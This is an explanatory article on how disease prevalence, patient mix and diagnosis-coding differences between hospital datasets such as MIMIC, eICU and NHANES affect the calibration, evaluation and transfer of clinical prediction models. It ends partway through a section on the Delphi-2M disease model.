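# Disease Rates in Hospital Training Data and the Transfer of Clinical AI Between Health Systems

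## What hospital records represent and how models are tested elsewhere

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that uses a patient's data to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease or come to harm. Developers build most of it by machine learning. They give a program the records and outcomes of past patients, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its estimates fit those outcomes. The result is called a model. The source hospital is the one whose patient records were used for training, and the target hospital is the one where doctors want to use the model.

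Prevalence is the share of a defined group of patients who have a condition or, for an event that arises during a stay, the share who develop it. Case mix is the composition of a hospital's patients by age, diagnosis, severity and reason for admission. Both affect what a model learns. A hospital that treats many patients with heart failure provides many examples of that condition, and perhaps only a handful of some other disease. The model also learns the hospital's rates. If one in five training patients with a certain pattern of blood results died, the model will estimate a risk of roughly 20% for the next patient with that pattern. At a target hospital where only one in twenty such patients dies, that estimate is four times the actual rate.

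### From a population to a record

A case of disease enters a hospital dataset only after several steps. Someone falls ill and decides to see a doctor, who sends them to hospital. The hospital admits some of the patients who arrive, and a few go on to intensive care, the unit for patients who need constant monitoring or life support. Someone orders the test that would reveal the disease. After discharge, a coder reads the notes and enters a diagnosis code, usually for billing. If people with the disease pass a step more often than people without it, the prevalence rises at that step.

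In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 10% have diabetes. Each year, 80% of adults with diabetes and 60% of the others see a doctor. Of those who see a doctor, the hospital admits 15% of the patients with diabetes and one in fifteen of the others. Of those admitted, 15% of the patients with diabetes and 10% of the others go to intensive care. Staff recognise diabetes in 90% of the intensive-care patients who have it, and coders enter a code for five in six of the recognised cases.

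| Group | Counted as having diabetes | Others | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the town | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10.0% |
| Saw a doctor | 8,000 | 54,000 | 12.9% |
| Entered hospital | 1,200 | 3,600 | 25.0% |
| Entered intensive care | 180 | 360 | 33.3% |
| Intensive care, by what staff recognised | 162 | 378 | 30.0% |
| Intensive care, by what coders entered | 135 | 405 | 25.0% |

The recorded figure of 25% differs from both the rate in the town and the true rate in intensive care. The 45 patients with unrecorded diabetes also become training examples of people without diabetes, which does more harm than the wrong total.

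The share of ill people who reach hospital differs between countries. *Unregulated access to health-care services is associated with overutilization* reports a 2011 survey that asked 3,500 Austrians aged 16 or over about their previous month. Some 64.6% had had a health complaint, 46.0% had received medical care, 3.5% had stayed in an ordinary hospital and 0.31% had stayed in an academic medical centre, the type of hospital that supplies most of the public datasets. Both hospital figures were 4.4 times those of a similar US study from 2001, though the academic-centre estimate is rough (its 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 0.56%). Differences in illness are unlikely to explain a gap this large, so Austrian wards presumably hold more people with milder disease.

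Disease rates can be much higher in hospital records than in the general population. In *CardioMeta*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a model on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a government survey that interviews and examines a sample of the US population, and then tested it on MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital. Diabetes affected 13.7% of the 18,742 adults in the survey and 31.8% of the 42,386 hospital patients. The corresponding rates were 10.8% and 35.1% for cardiovascular disease, and 36.9% and 55.2% for hypertension.

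Selection into hospital explains only part of the gap, because the two sources also define the diseases differently. NHANES counts a person as having diabetes based on a reported diagnosis, medication or a blood test, and relies entirely on self-report for cardiovascular disease. For the hospital patients, the researchers used diagnosis codes, supplemented by early medication and measurements. The hospital patients were also older, with a median age of 64, compared with 48 in the survey. Adjusting for age would reduce the difference, but the unadjusted difference is the one that applies when a model is moved from one dataset to the other.

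A dataset can be called "representative" only if the group it represents is named. MIMIC-IV includes nearly every adult who came to one hospital's emergency department or intensive care units over a span of years. It covers those patients almost completely, but it is a poor sample of Massachusetts or of a small rural hospital, and adding more patients from the same hospital would not improve it. Rates from within the dataset also need a named group, because they differ between groups. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports in-hospital deaths in 2.1% of 431,231 hospital admissions and 11.6% of 73,181 intensive-care stays.

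### The public intensive-care databases

Privacy rules keep most hospital records out of researchers' reach, so much of the field relies on a few de-identified databases. Nearly all of them come from intensive care, where monitors and frequent blood tests produce dense data. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, found 1,307 clinical studies that drew on such databases up to August 2022. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III, and 1,186 used only one database. In 689 of the studies, the corresponding author worked in China, while almost all the patients were American. *Harnessing Big Data in Critical Care*, an account of a newer Austrian database, points out that reusing the same databases so often raises the risk of selection bias.

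| Database | Place | Years | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Boston, one hospital | 2001–2012 | 38,597 adults |
| MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | Boston, the same hospital | 2008–2022 | 364,627, of whom 65,366 in intensive care |
| eICU | United States, 208 hospitals | 2014–2015 | 139,367 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam, one hospital | 2003–2016 | 20,109 |
| HiRID | Bern, one hospital | 2005–2016 | about 34,000 admissions |
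| SICdb | Salzburg, one hospital | 2013–2021 | 21,583 |
| Zhejiang database | Zhejiang, China, one hospital | 2012–2022 | 7,638 |
| MIMIC-BR | Brazil, Einstein Hospital Israelita | three undisclosed years within 2015–2025 | 30,599 adults |

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a database that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology builds from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the third edition, which holds 53,423 intensive-care stays by adults. Their median age was 65.8, and 11.5% of their hospital admissions ended in death. Case mix varied widely between units within the hospital. Infections were the main diagnosis in 16.7% of stays that began in the medical unit and 0.8% of those that began in the cardiac surgery recovery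 unit. For diseases of the heart and circulation, the shares were 13.6% and 78.6% respectively.

MIMIC-IV includes patients from outside intensive care. Of its 364,627 people, 223,452 had at least one hospital stay and 141,175 came only to the emergency department (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Two models described as "trained on MIMIC-IV" may therefore have learned from very different groups of patients.

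The eICU database contains records generated by a service that Philips Healthcare sells, in which a remote team monitors intensive-care patients. For *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) randomly sampled patients from each hospital in that archive, preserving each hospital's share, to produce a dataset of 200,859 stays. The sample reflects the hospitals that bought the service rather than American hospitals as a whole, with 33% of stays coming from the Midwest and 7% from the Northeast. Only 19 of the 208 hospitals were teaching hospitals, though they accounted for 26% of the stays. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC did not take part in the Philips programme, so researchers often train a model on one of the two databases and test it on the other.

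Researchers have fewer public databases to choose from outside the United States. In *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets*, Sauer, Dam and colleagues (2022) searched for every public database on adult intensive care and found four: MIMIC-IV, eICU, the Amsterdam database and HiRID from Bern. All four come from rich Western countries with white majorities. The Salzburg database was released in 2023, and *Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb)* (Sadeghi, Hempel and colleagues, 2024) compared it with MIMIC-IV. Also in 2023, Jin, Chen and colleagues released a database of 8,180 hospital admissions from Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital, described in *Establishment of a Chinese critical care database from electronic healthcare records*. All of these databases are drawn from hospital records, whereas Taiwan's national insurance database is drawn from claims.

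The newest addition, *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues, 2026), contains records of 30,599 adults who all spent time in intensive care. The table of in-hospital deaths in its first release has 46 entries, which would imply a death rate of 0.15%. The American and European databases have death rates of 5% to 10% in intensive care alone. Missing records are a far more likely explanation than exceptional survival, and a mortality model trained on that table would make meaningless predictions. PhysioNet, the online archive that hosts the database, has carried an updated version since August 2026.

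### Measuring a model at a new hospital

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital or country that supplied none of its training data. Testing on a random fifth of the source hospital's patients, held back from training, does not qualify. Training on MIMIC-III and testing on MIMIC-IV does not qualify either, because the two datasets share a hospital and several years of admissions.

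A small example, again with invented numbers, illustrates the usual measures of performance. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients at its source hospital into three levels of risk, then does the same for 1,000 patients at a target hospital where the disease is one-tenth as common.

| Risk the model gives | Source hospital: patients | of whom ill | Target hospital: patients | of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
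| 50% | 100 | 50 | 60 | 5 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 400 | 4 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 540 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The model is perfectly calibrated at the source hospital, where half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% are ill, a tenth of those with a predicted risk of 10% are ill, and so on. At the target hospital, its predicted risks add up to about 81 expected cases, but there are only 10.

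Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. If the model raises an alert for everyone at the 50% level, the source hospital gets 100 alerts, of which 50 are correct, and the target hospital gets 60, of which 5 are correct. The positive predictive value therefore falls from 50% to 8%, because the target hospital has fewer ill patients and about the same number of well ones. The alert still distinguishes ill patients from well ones equally well. In both hospitals, its sensitivity, the share of ill patients who trigger an alert, is 50%, and its specificity, the share of well patients who do not, is 94%.

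AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random well patient, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the source hospital has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of ill and well patients. The ill patient scores higher in the equivalent of 73,000 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. The target hospital's AUROC is also 0.81, from 8,030 of 9,900 pairs. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it does not depend on prevalence. This makes it useful for comparing hospitals, but a model can keep its AUROC while its risk estimates are wrong by a factor of six or more.

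AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is the average positive predictive value over all possible alert thresholds, with each threshold weighted by the additional share of ill patients detected there. It is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.33, for the source hospital and 0.05 for the target hospital. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.10 at the source and 0.01 at the target, so AUPRCs from different places cannot be compared without also reporting the prevalence in each.

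The Hossain study shows with real patients how higher prevalence can hide a drop in performance. When the researchers moved their model from NHANES to MIMIC-IV without changes, its AUROC, averaged over the three diseases, fell from 0.839 to 0.746, while its AUPRC fell only from 0.536 to 0.512. The AUPRC expected from random guessing equals the prevalence, which averaged 22% in the survey patients used for testing and 41% in the hospital patients. The model's AUPRC was therefore about 0.32 above chance in the survey patients and about 0.11 above chance in the hospital patients.

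The same researchers also removed the calibration step, which adjusts the model's probabilities, and tested the model again on survey participants. The AUROC stayed at 0.839, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 0.024 to 0.055. Published work mostly reports AUROC. Kallout and colleagues found that 436 of 594 prediction studies gave an AUROC, with a median of 0.84. Their tally includes no measure of calibration.

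### Prevalence, patients, practice and recording

The invented target hospital differs from its source only in the proportion of patients who are ill, a difference called prevalence shift. The distribution of scores among ill patients is the same at both hospitals, as is the distribution among well patients. Prevalence shift is the mildest of the problems because recalibration can repair it. Recalibration adjusts the output probabilities without changing what the model has learned about patients, and here it takes only a short formula that uses the old and new prevalence.

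A change in the kind of patient is harder to correct. Suppose the 10 ill patients at the target hospital come in earlier in their disease, so that only 2 of them reach the 50% level, 4 are at 10% and 4 are at 2%. The AUROC drops to 0.60, and rescaling the probabilities cannot restore it because the patients are now in the wrong order. This is a spectrum effect, a change in a test's sensitivity or specificity that arises because the ill or the well patients differ in kind between settings. The public databases differ enough that such effects could arise between them. Sauer and colleagues found that 18.3% of urgent patients died in intensive care in Amsterdam, compared with 6.2% in eICU. Among patients with planned admissions, the figures were 6.8% and 1.9%, so a different balance of urgent and planned admissions cannot explain the gap.

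Clinical practice also differs between hospitals, and the data do not cleanly separate it from severity of illness. In Amsterdam, 83% of patients were on a ventilator and 69% received drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 21% and 12% in eICU. Sauer and colleagues attribute such differences to how hospitals organise intensive care, whom they admit and how they treat them. A model trained on eICU could learn that being on a ventilator marks the sickest fifth of patients, which would be of little use in a unit where most patients are on one. The median hospital stay was 17 days in the Zhejiang database and 6.9 in MIMIC-III, so complications and deaths in Zhejiang had more time to occur in hospital and enter the record. The Zhejiang hospital also discharged 16% of patients as "not cured", and a model that predicts in-hospital death counts all of them as survivors.

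Hospitals can record different disease rates even when their patients are equally sick. Sadeghi and colleagues report at least one additional disease in 47.6% of Salzburg patients and 83.8% of MIMIC-IV patients in Boston, but the Salzburg file contains only main diagnoses, whereas Boston coders could enter up to 39 diagnoses per stay. Heart rate appears 56.8 times an hour in Salzburg and 1.09 times in Boston because Salzburg stored the monitor's output and Boston stored the entries in the bedside chart. In eICU, Pollard and colleagues found diabetes on the active problem list for 7.28% of patients, about half the rate among the general adult population in NHANES, even though the eICU patients were critically ill and had a median age of 65. The database also has no bacterial culture results from 89% of its hospitals because staff had to enter them by hand. A model that treats a missing entry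 as evidence of health will make errors on these data, and neither recalibration nor fine-tuning (further training on the target hospital's own patients) can recover a diagnosis that nobody recorded.

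## Diagnosis rates in US intensive care and which conditions a model learns

A small hospital may have too few patients and too little computing power to build its own model. It can instead take a model from a large hospital and continue training it on local patients. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (King, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of data and tasks, for testing this approach. The model is trained first on MIMIC-III data from Boston and then on data from the eICU hospitals in one US region.

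One task is to recognise which of 25 conditions a patient has. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) created the list by grouping the billing codes in MIMIC-III into broad categories. King and colleagues counted how often each condition occurs in each place's records. Twelve of the 25 appear here, along with in-hospital deaths among patients who spent at least 48 hours in intensive care.

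| Share of stays (%) | Boston | South | Midwest | West | Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 18.1 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 29.6 |
| Stroke and other acute cerebrovascular disease | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 7.3 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Septicaemia | 14.3 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Pneumonia | 13.9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.1 |
| Acute kidney failure | 21.4 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
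| Heart failure | 26.8 | 10.7 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| Essential hypertension | 41.9 | 18.5 | 7.7 | 15.9 | 20.1 |
| Disorders of lipid metabolism | 29.0 | 6.0 | 0.75 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | 32.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Diabetes without complications | 19.3 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| Complications of surgical or medical care | 20.8 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| Death in hospital | 13.2 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 14.4 | 13.6 |

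Heart failure is 3.6 times as common in the Boston records as in the Midwestern ones. Complications of care are 28 times as common.

### Disease, referral or coding

The Boston patients may really have had more heart failure, perhaps because other hospitals send heart patients there. Heart failure may also have gone unrecorded in many Midwestern patients.

The two databases record diagnoses differently. In Boston, coders assigned billing codes for the whole hospital admission. In eICU, staff picked a patient's active problems from drop-down lists during the intensive-care stay. A doctor treating a stroke has little reason to add an old cholesterol disorder to that list, whereas a coder works through the whole chart. The rates fit this explanation. For stroke, gastrointestinal bleeding and respiratory failure, which often bring people into intensive care, every region's rate is within a factor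 of two of Boston's. The largest gaps are in long-standing conditions and complications.

Diabetes is the clearest case of a recording problem. Pollard and colleagues explain that the eICU entry for controlled type 2 diabetes has a diagnosis code, but the plain entry "diabetes mellitus" has none because it does not specify the type. A study that identifies conditions by code therefore misses patients who have only the plain entry. This probably explains much of the gap between the recorded rates of 19.3% in Boston and at most 1.1% elsewhere.

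The eICU data are inconsistent on coronary atherosclerosis, the narrowing of the heart's arteries. Hospitals in eICU also record a reason for admission, using a separate system for scoring severity. Among stays with a grouped reason for admission, 4.3% were for coronary bypass surgery and 7.6% for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. Nearly all the bypass patients and most of those with acute coronary syndrome would have had narrowed arteries, yet the condition appears in only 1.4% to 4.4% of stays in the regional table.

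Referral can explain part of the gap in heart disease. In figures from Johnson and colleagues, 33% of adult intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III began in the coronary care or cardiac surgery unit. In eICU, about 22% of stays were in cardiac units of some kind. Boston's share of cardiac stays was therefore 1.5 times the eICU share, while its rate of recorded heart failure was 3.6 times the Midwestern rate. The comparison is rough, because more than half of eICU stays were in mixed units that also treat heart patients, and a teaching hospital may attract sicker patients to the same type of unit.

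Referral accounts for even less of the gap in complications. About 14% of eICU stays were in dedicated surgical and cardiac surgery units. Even if only those patients had complications, at Boston's overall rate of 20.8%, complications would appear in 2.9% of all eICU stays. The regional rates are lower, from 0.75% to 1.4%.

Hospital records are less likely to miss a death than a diagnosis, and death rates do not suggest that patients outside Boston were much healthier. Patients in the West died slightly more often than those in Boston, but their records list heart failure only a third as often. Patients in the Midwest died less often, so some of the region's lower disease rates may be real.

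Recording also varies within eICU, even though its hospitals use the same software. Lipid disorders are recorded ten times as often in the Northeast as in the Midwest. Northeastern staff also entered coma scores about every two hours, compared with every nine hours in the Midwest, so fuller charting may explain some of the difference. The Northeast has only 13 hospitals in the database, so the recording habits of a few could shift its rates. In about one in eight hospitals, fewer than 60% of stays have any entry in the diagnosis table.

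Diagnosis rates also depend on which patients a study includes. *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani, 2020) looked for the same 25 conditions in eICU and found acute cerebrovascular disease in 10.8% of patients, a higher rate than in any of the four regions. The study included only patients with a recorded diagnosis, 49,299 out of 73,718, which probably explains most of the difference.

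Recording is probably the main cause of the gap for uncomplicated diabetes and complications of care. It is less clear how much of the heart failure gap comes from recording and how much from real differences in disease rates. Reviewers would have to apply one definition of heart failure to the notes in both databases, but the makers of eICU removed its free-text notes to protect privacy. The Boston data are also older, so changes in care and coding over time add to the uncertainty.

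A comparison from Florida avoids one of these problems because all its diagnoses come from hospital-wide records rather than an intensive-care problem list. In *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an automated way to choose a model's design. They used data from five sites in OneFlorida+, a research network of Florida health systems, and from MIMIC-IV in Boston.

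| | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D | Site E | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary atherosclerosis (% of admissions) | 6.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 23.3 |
| Heart failure (%) | 13.9 | 16.1 | 14.4 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 16.3 |
| Disorders of lipid metabolism (%) | 34.8 | 28.0 | 27.8 | 23.9 | 3.9 | 36.1 |
| Death in hospital (%) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Diagnoses per admission (mean) | 10.8 | 14.2 | 19.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

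Site E has the lowest rates of all three conditions and the highest death rate in Florida. It also has by far the fewest diagnoses per admission, so its low disease rates are likely due to incomplete coding. Site C has only a fifth as much coronary atherosclerosis as Boston, but incomplete coding does not explain this difference, because Site C has far more diagnoses per admission and almost as much heart failure. Boston may attract more patients with coronary disease, or the sites may use different codes for it, and the published rates are consistent with either explanation.

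### From the number of cases to what a model learns

Whatever their cause, the recorded rates determine what a model sees during training. For each stay, the model outputs a probability that the patient has the condition. A formula called the loss measures how far these probabilities are from the recorded answers. King and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which for one condition is

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

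Here N is the number of stays, p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the record contains the condition and 0 otherwise. A stay with the condition adds −log p, which is large when p is low. A stay without it adds −log(1 − p). The training program changes the model's internal numbers in small steps that reduce the total.

Because the sum runs over patients, a rare condition has few terms from patients who have it. In 20,000 stays, Boston's rate of complications gives about 4,150 positive cases and the Midwestern rate gives 150. If the model starts by assigning every patient the average risk, its loss is 0.51 at the Boston rate and 0.044 at the Midwestern rate. Learning to predict complications can reduce the loss by at most these amounts, since it cannot fall below zero. The networks in these studies share internal layers among all 25 conditions, so a change that improves predictions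 for a common condition usually reduces the total loss more than a change that improves them for a rare condition.

Small numbers also leave some types of a condition with very few examples. Complications of care include many different problems, from bleeding after surgery to infected catheters. If one type makes up 2% of them, the training data contain 83 examples at the Boston rate and 3 at the Midwestern rate. A trait found in 10% of patients has a one in a thousand chance of occurring in all three, so among a thousand such traits unrelated to the complication, about one would do so by chance. The model could learn to treat that trait as a sign of the complication. It is practically impossible for all 83 patients to share such a trait by chance.

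A larger hospital can supply fewer cases of a condition. To predict diagnoses at a patient's next admission within six months, Li and colleagues had 9,195 training patients at Site E and 3,866 in MIMIC-IV. If coronary atherosclerosis were as common at those admissions as it is in each dataset overall, Site E would supply about 100 cases and MIMIC-IV about 900. The two local models still had almost the same AUROC averaged over the task's 18 conditions, 0.79 and 0.80, so having fewer cases of one condition need not lower the average.

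A model is also harder to test on rare conditions. A test set of 3,000 stays would contain about 620 complications at the Boston rate and 22 at the Midwestern rate. If the model detected half of them, the 95% margin of error on its sensitivity would be about 4 percentage points in Boston and 21 in the Midwest. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues trained and tested their eICU model five times, using a different split of the data each time. The AUROC was 0.833 with a spread of 0.003 for respiratory failure, which affected 24.1% of patients, and 0.685 with a spread of 0.039 for complications, which affected 1.1%.

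### Common conditions that models recognise poorly

Harutyunyan and colleagues found no positive correlation between how common a condition was and how well it was recognized, as measured by AUROC. Their best network did worst on essential hypertension, the most common of the 25 conditions. Some of that network's results appear here, next to those of the eICU model that Sheikhalishahi and colleagues trained.

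| Condition | MIMIC-III: prevalence | AUROC | eICU: prevalence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential hypertension | 41.9% | 0.68 | 20.3% | 0.72 |
| Cardiac dysrhythmias | 32.1% | 0.69 | 16.5% | 0.76 |
| Complications of care | 20.7% | 0.72 | 1.1% | 0.68 |
| Diabetes without complications | 19.3% | 0.80 | 0.6% | 0.62 |
| Respiratory failure | 18.1% | 0.91 | 24.1% | 0.83 |
| Diabetes with complications | 9.5% | 0.87 | 4.7% | 0.94 |
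| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 7.5% | 0.91 | 10.8% | 0.94 |

The Boston network receives 17 measurements, including blood pressure, glucose and scores for consciousness. A stroke often affects consciousness, so those scores help the network recognise one. Hypertension is harder to recognise, because bleeding, infection and drugs change blood pressure in intensive care, and a patient whose blood pressure tablets work may have normal readings. Acute conditions were generally easier to recognise than chronic ones, with average AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75.

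Inconsistent labels limit a model's measured performance, and adding more patients does not remove that limit. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients have hypertension, and coders enter it for a random 40 of those 60. A model that identified hypertension perfectly would give the same high score to the 40 coded patients and the 20 uncoded ones. Its measured AUROC would be 0.83, because those 20 count as patients without the condition. The Boston codes also have no timestamps and apply to the whole admission, so a model is marked wrong if it fails to identify, from intensive-care data, a complication that developed after the patient left intensive care.

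The two kinds of diabetes in eICU show how rarity and poor labels can combine. Diabetes with complications is fairly rare, but the model recognises it well, probably because glucose is one of its inputs. Uncomplicated diabetes has only about 300 positive cases. Many other patients with diabetes are probably labelled negative because of the uncoded drop-down entry, so the model is trained on similar patients with opposite labels.

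The results from the two databases are not directly comparable because the eICU model also receives the reason for admission, which can largely reveal the diagnosis. When Sheikhalishahi and colleagues used only numerical inputs, which excluded the reason for admission and the consciousness scores, the AUROC for acute cerebrovascular disease fell from 0.94 to 0.74. For complications it fell to 0.54, close to chance.

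### Class weighting and oversampling

Developers often try to compensate for a condition's rarity by giving positive cases more influence. Class weighting multiplies the loss for each positive case by a fixed number. Random oversampling copies positive cases until they are as numerous as the negatives, while undersampling discards negatives. SMOTE creates artificial cases by blending the measurements of similar real ones.

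With 150 complications among 20,000 stays, balancing the groups requires giving each positive case a weight of 132, or including 132 copies of it. This gives complications more influence on training, which can help if common cases would otherwise dominate. But the data still contain only 150 patients with complications. Copying cannot add types of complication missing from those 150, and heavy repetition makes it easier for the model to memorise accidental features.

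Balancing also distorts the predicted risks, because the model learns from data in which half the patients have the condition. Balancing multiplies the predicted odds by (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, which is 132 in this example. A patient at the average risk of 0.75% gets a predicted risk of 50%, and a patient with a true risk of 2% gets 73%.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Compared with training on the original data, oversampling lowered the typical AUROC by 0.002 and SMOTE lowered it by 0.01, while undersampling made no clear difference. All three methods worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome.

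One of the datasets came from the NHANES survey, where 4.0% of 45,431 participants had undiagnosed type 2 diabetes. Oversampling left the AUROC of one model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. The reported calibration implies that a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 4%, consistent with the odds formula. Recalibration can reverse this distortion, but it cannot repair the loss of AUROC that artificial cases can cause. With SMOTE, which generates such cases, the AUROC of another model on the same data fell from 0.84 to 0.73.

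In one case, undersampling improved the AUROC of a model that predicted low blood sugar in eICU from 0.88 to 0.91, though the model's AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and its Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. That dataset had 3.7 million readings, so the developers could discard many negatives and still have enough data. In a dataset of 5,636 people with prediabetes, of whom about 3% died of cardiovascular disease, undersampling cut the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.65. Each of the ten tasks had a single outcome, so the study is weaker evidence about networks that learn 25 conditions together.

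Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and changing the alert threshold instead of balancing the data. If balancing leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, an alert threshold of 50% in the balanced model selects the same patients as a threshold of 0.75% in the original. The hospital then detects just as many cases with the original model and keeps usable risk estimates.

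### Learning one region after another

King and colleagues trained each model on MIMIC-III and then on one eICU region. The models recognised the 25 conditions and also predicted death in hospital, death within the next 24 hours and the remaining length of stay. The researchers then tested each model on unseen patients from Boston and the new region, and repeated the whole process five times.

Further training can erase what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The second round of training reduces the loss only for the new region's patients, so it can change the model's parameters in ways that improve predictions for them but ruin predictions for Boston. Conflicting labels make such changes more likely. A model trained to predict complications in a fifth of patients must learn to predict them in fewer than one in a hundred.

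The benchmark tests two established remedies. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each of the model's internal numbers matters for the Boston predictions and penalizes changes to the important ones. Replay stores data from some Boston stays (500 in the diagnosis task) and mixes it into later training. Ordinary replay adds a stored stay for every new one, so each stored stay can recur many times. King and colleagues also tried a version that uses each stored stay at most once per pass through the new data, both alone and with the penalty.

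Before the move, the model's AUROC for the 25 conditions was 0.763 in Boston. After the second round of training, its average AUROC across Boston and the new region was as follows.

| Method | South | Midwest | West | Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 0.662 | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.677 |
| Penalty only | 0.662 | 0.658 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Ordinary replay | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.725 | 0.718 |
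| Adjusted replay | 0.741 | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.720 |
| Adjusted replay and penalty | 0.744 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.722 |

These averages do not measure forgetting directly, because an average of 0.662 could mean 0.66 in both places, or 0.56 in Boston and 0.76 in the South. But replay adds only Boston patients, so most of its benefit probably came from better results in Boston. If all of it did, the Boston AUROC after training on the South was about 0.16 higher with the best method than with further training alone. The penalty by itself made little difference.

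The averages also give all 25 conditions equal weight, including some with very few test cases. eICU has 14,429 stays from the Northeast in total, and a test set of 15% of them would contain at most about 17 patients with the upper respiratory conditions on the list.

Predictions of death were much less affected by the move. The AUROC was 0.836 in Boston beforehand, and the two-place average was between 0.846 and 0.853 after further training alone. Death means the same thing in every hospital but a recorded diagnosis may not, which could explain why diagnosis predictions got worse by more. Labelling differences cannot be the whole explanation, though, because predictions of remaining length of stay also got worse. Their agreement with the true values, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.33 in Boston to a two-place average of 0.10 or less. The best method for each region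 raised it only to between 0.18 and 0.23.

The benchmark gives equal weight to the old and new hospitals, but a Midwestern hospital mainly needs a model that works for its own patients. Retaining what the model learned from Boston's data helps if the thousands of complications recorded there help it recognise problems that are rare in the local data. It can do harm if the model also retains patterns from Boston's coding practices and overestimates the local rate. A practical drawback of replay is that Boston would have to send patient records along with the model. Training on several hospitals at once would avoid this form of forgetting, because the loss would include patients from all of them throughout training.

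## A disease-prediction model taken from Britain to Denmark

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested a model in another country without changing its parameters, whereas King and colleagues had trained every model further in its new region. The model, Delphi-2M, estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases from their past diagnoses. The researchers trained it on British volunteers and tested it on 1.93 million people in Denmark. Its average AUROC for predicting diagnoses one to two years ahead was 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark.

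### How the model works

Delphi-2M is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A chatbot reads text as a series of tokens, mostly fragments of words, and predicts the next one. In Delphi-2M, a token is a diagnosis, paired with the person's age in days when it first entered their records. A history might be asthma at 12, high blood pressure at 51 and type 2 diabetes at 58. The diagnoses come from the upper level of ICD-10, the international system of disease codes. The model also takes sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking as inputs, but does not predict them.

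Young people can go decades without a diagnosis while their risks change with age. The researchers therefore inserted "no event" tokens at random ages, about one every five years, so that the model updates its estimates during healthy periods.

For each history, the model calculates a rate for every disease and for death. Suppose a 60-year-old has a rate of 0.02 a year for type 2 diabetes, 0.01 for a heart attack and 0.47 for everything else combined. The total is 0.5 events a year, so the average wait for the next event is two years. The chance that the next event is diabetes is 0.02 / 0.5, or 4%. The chance of diabetes within a year is 1 − exp(−0.02), or about 2%.

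During training, the model sees which event came next and how long it took. If r is the rate it gave that event, R is the total of all its rates and T is the actual wait, the loss is

L = −log(r / R) + (RT − log R) = RT − log r

The first part is large if the model gave the event a low probability, and the part in brackets is large if it predicted the time until the event badly. The loss is lowest when each rate equals the number of new diagnoses per person per year among training participants with similar histories. Delphi-2M therefore learns both how often the British volunteers received each diagnosis and which of them were at higher risk.

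The model can also simulate a person's future. It draws an event and a waiting time at random from its rates, adds them to the history and repeats the process.

### The British volunteers

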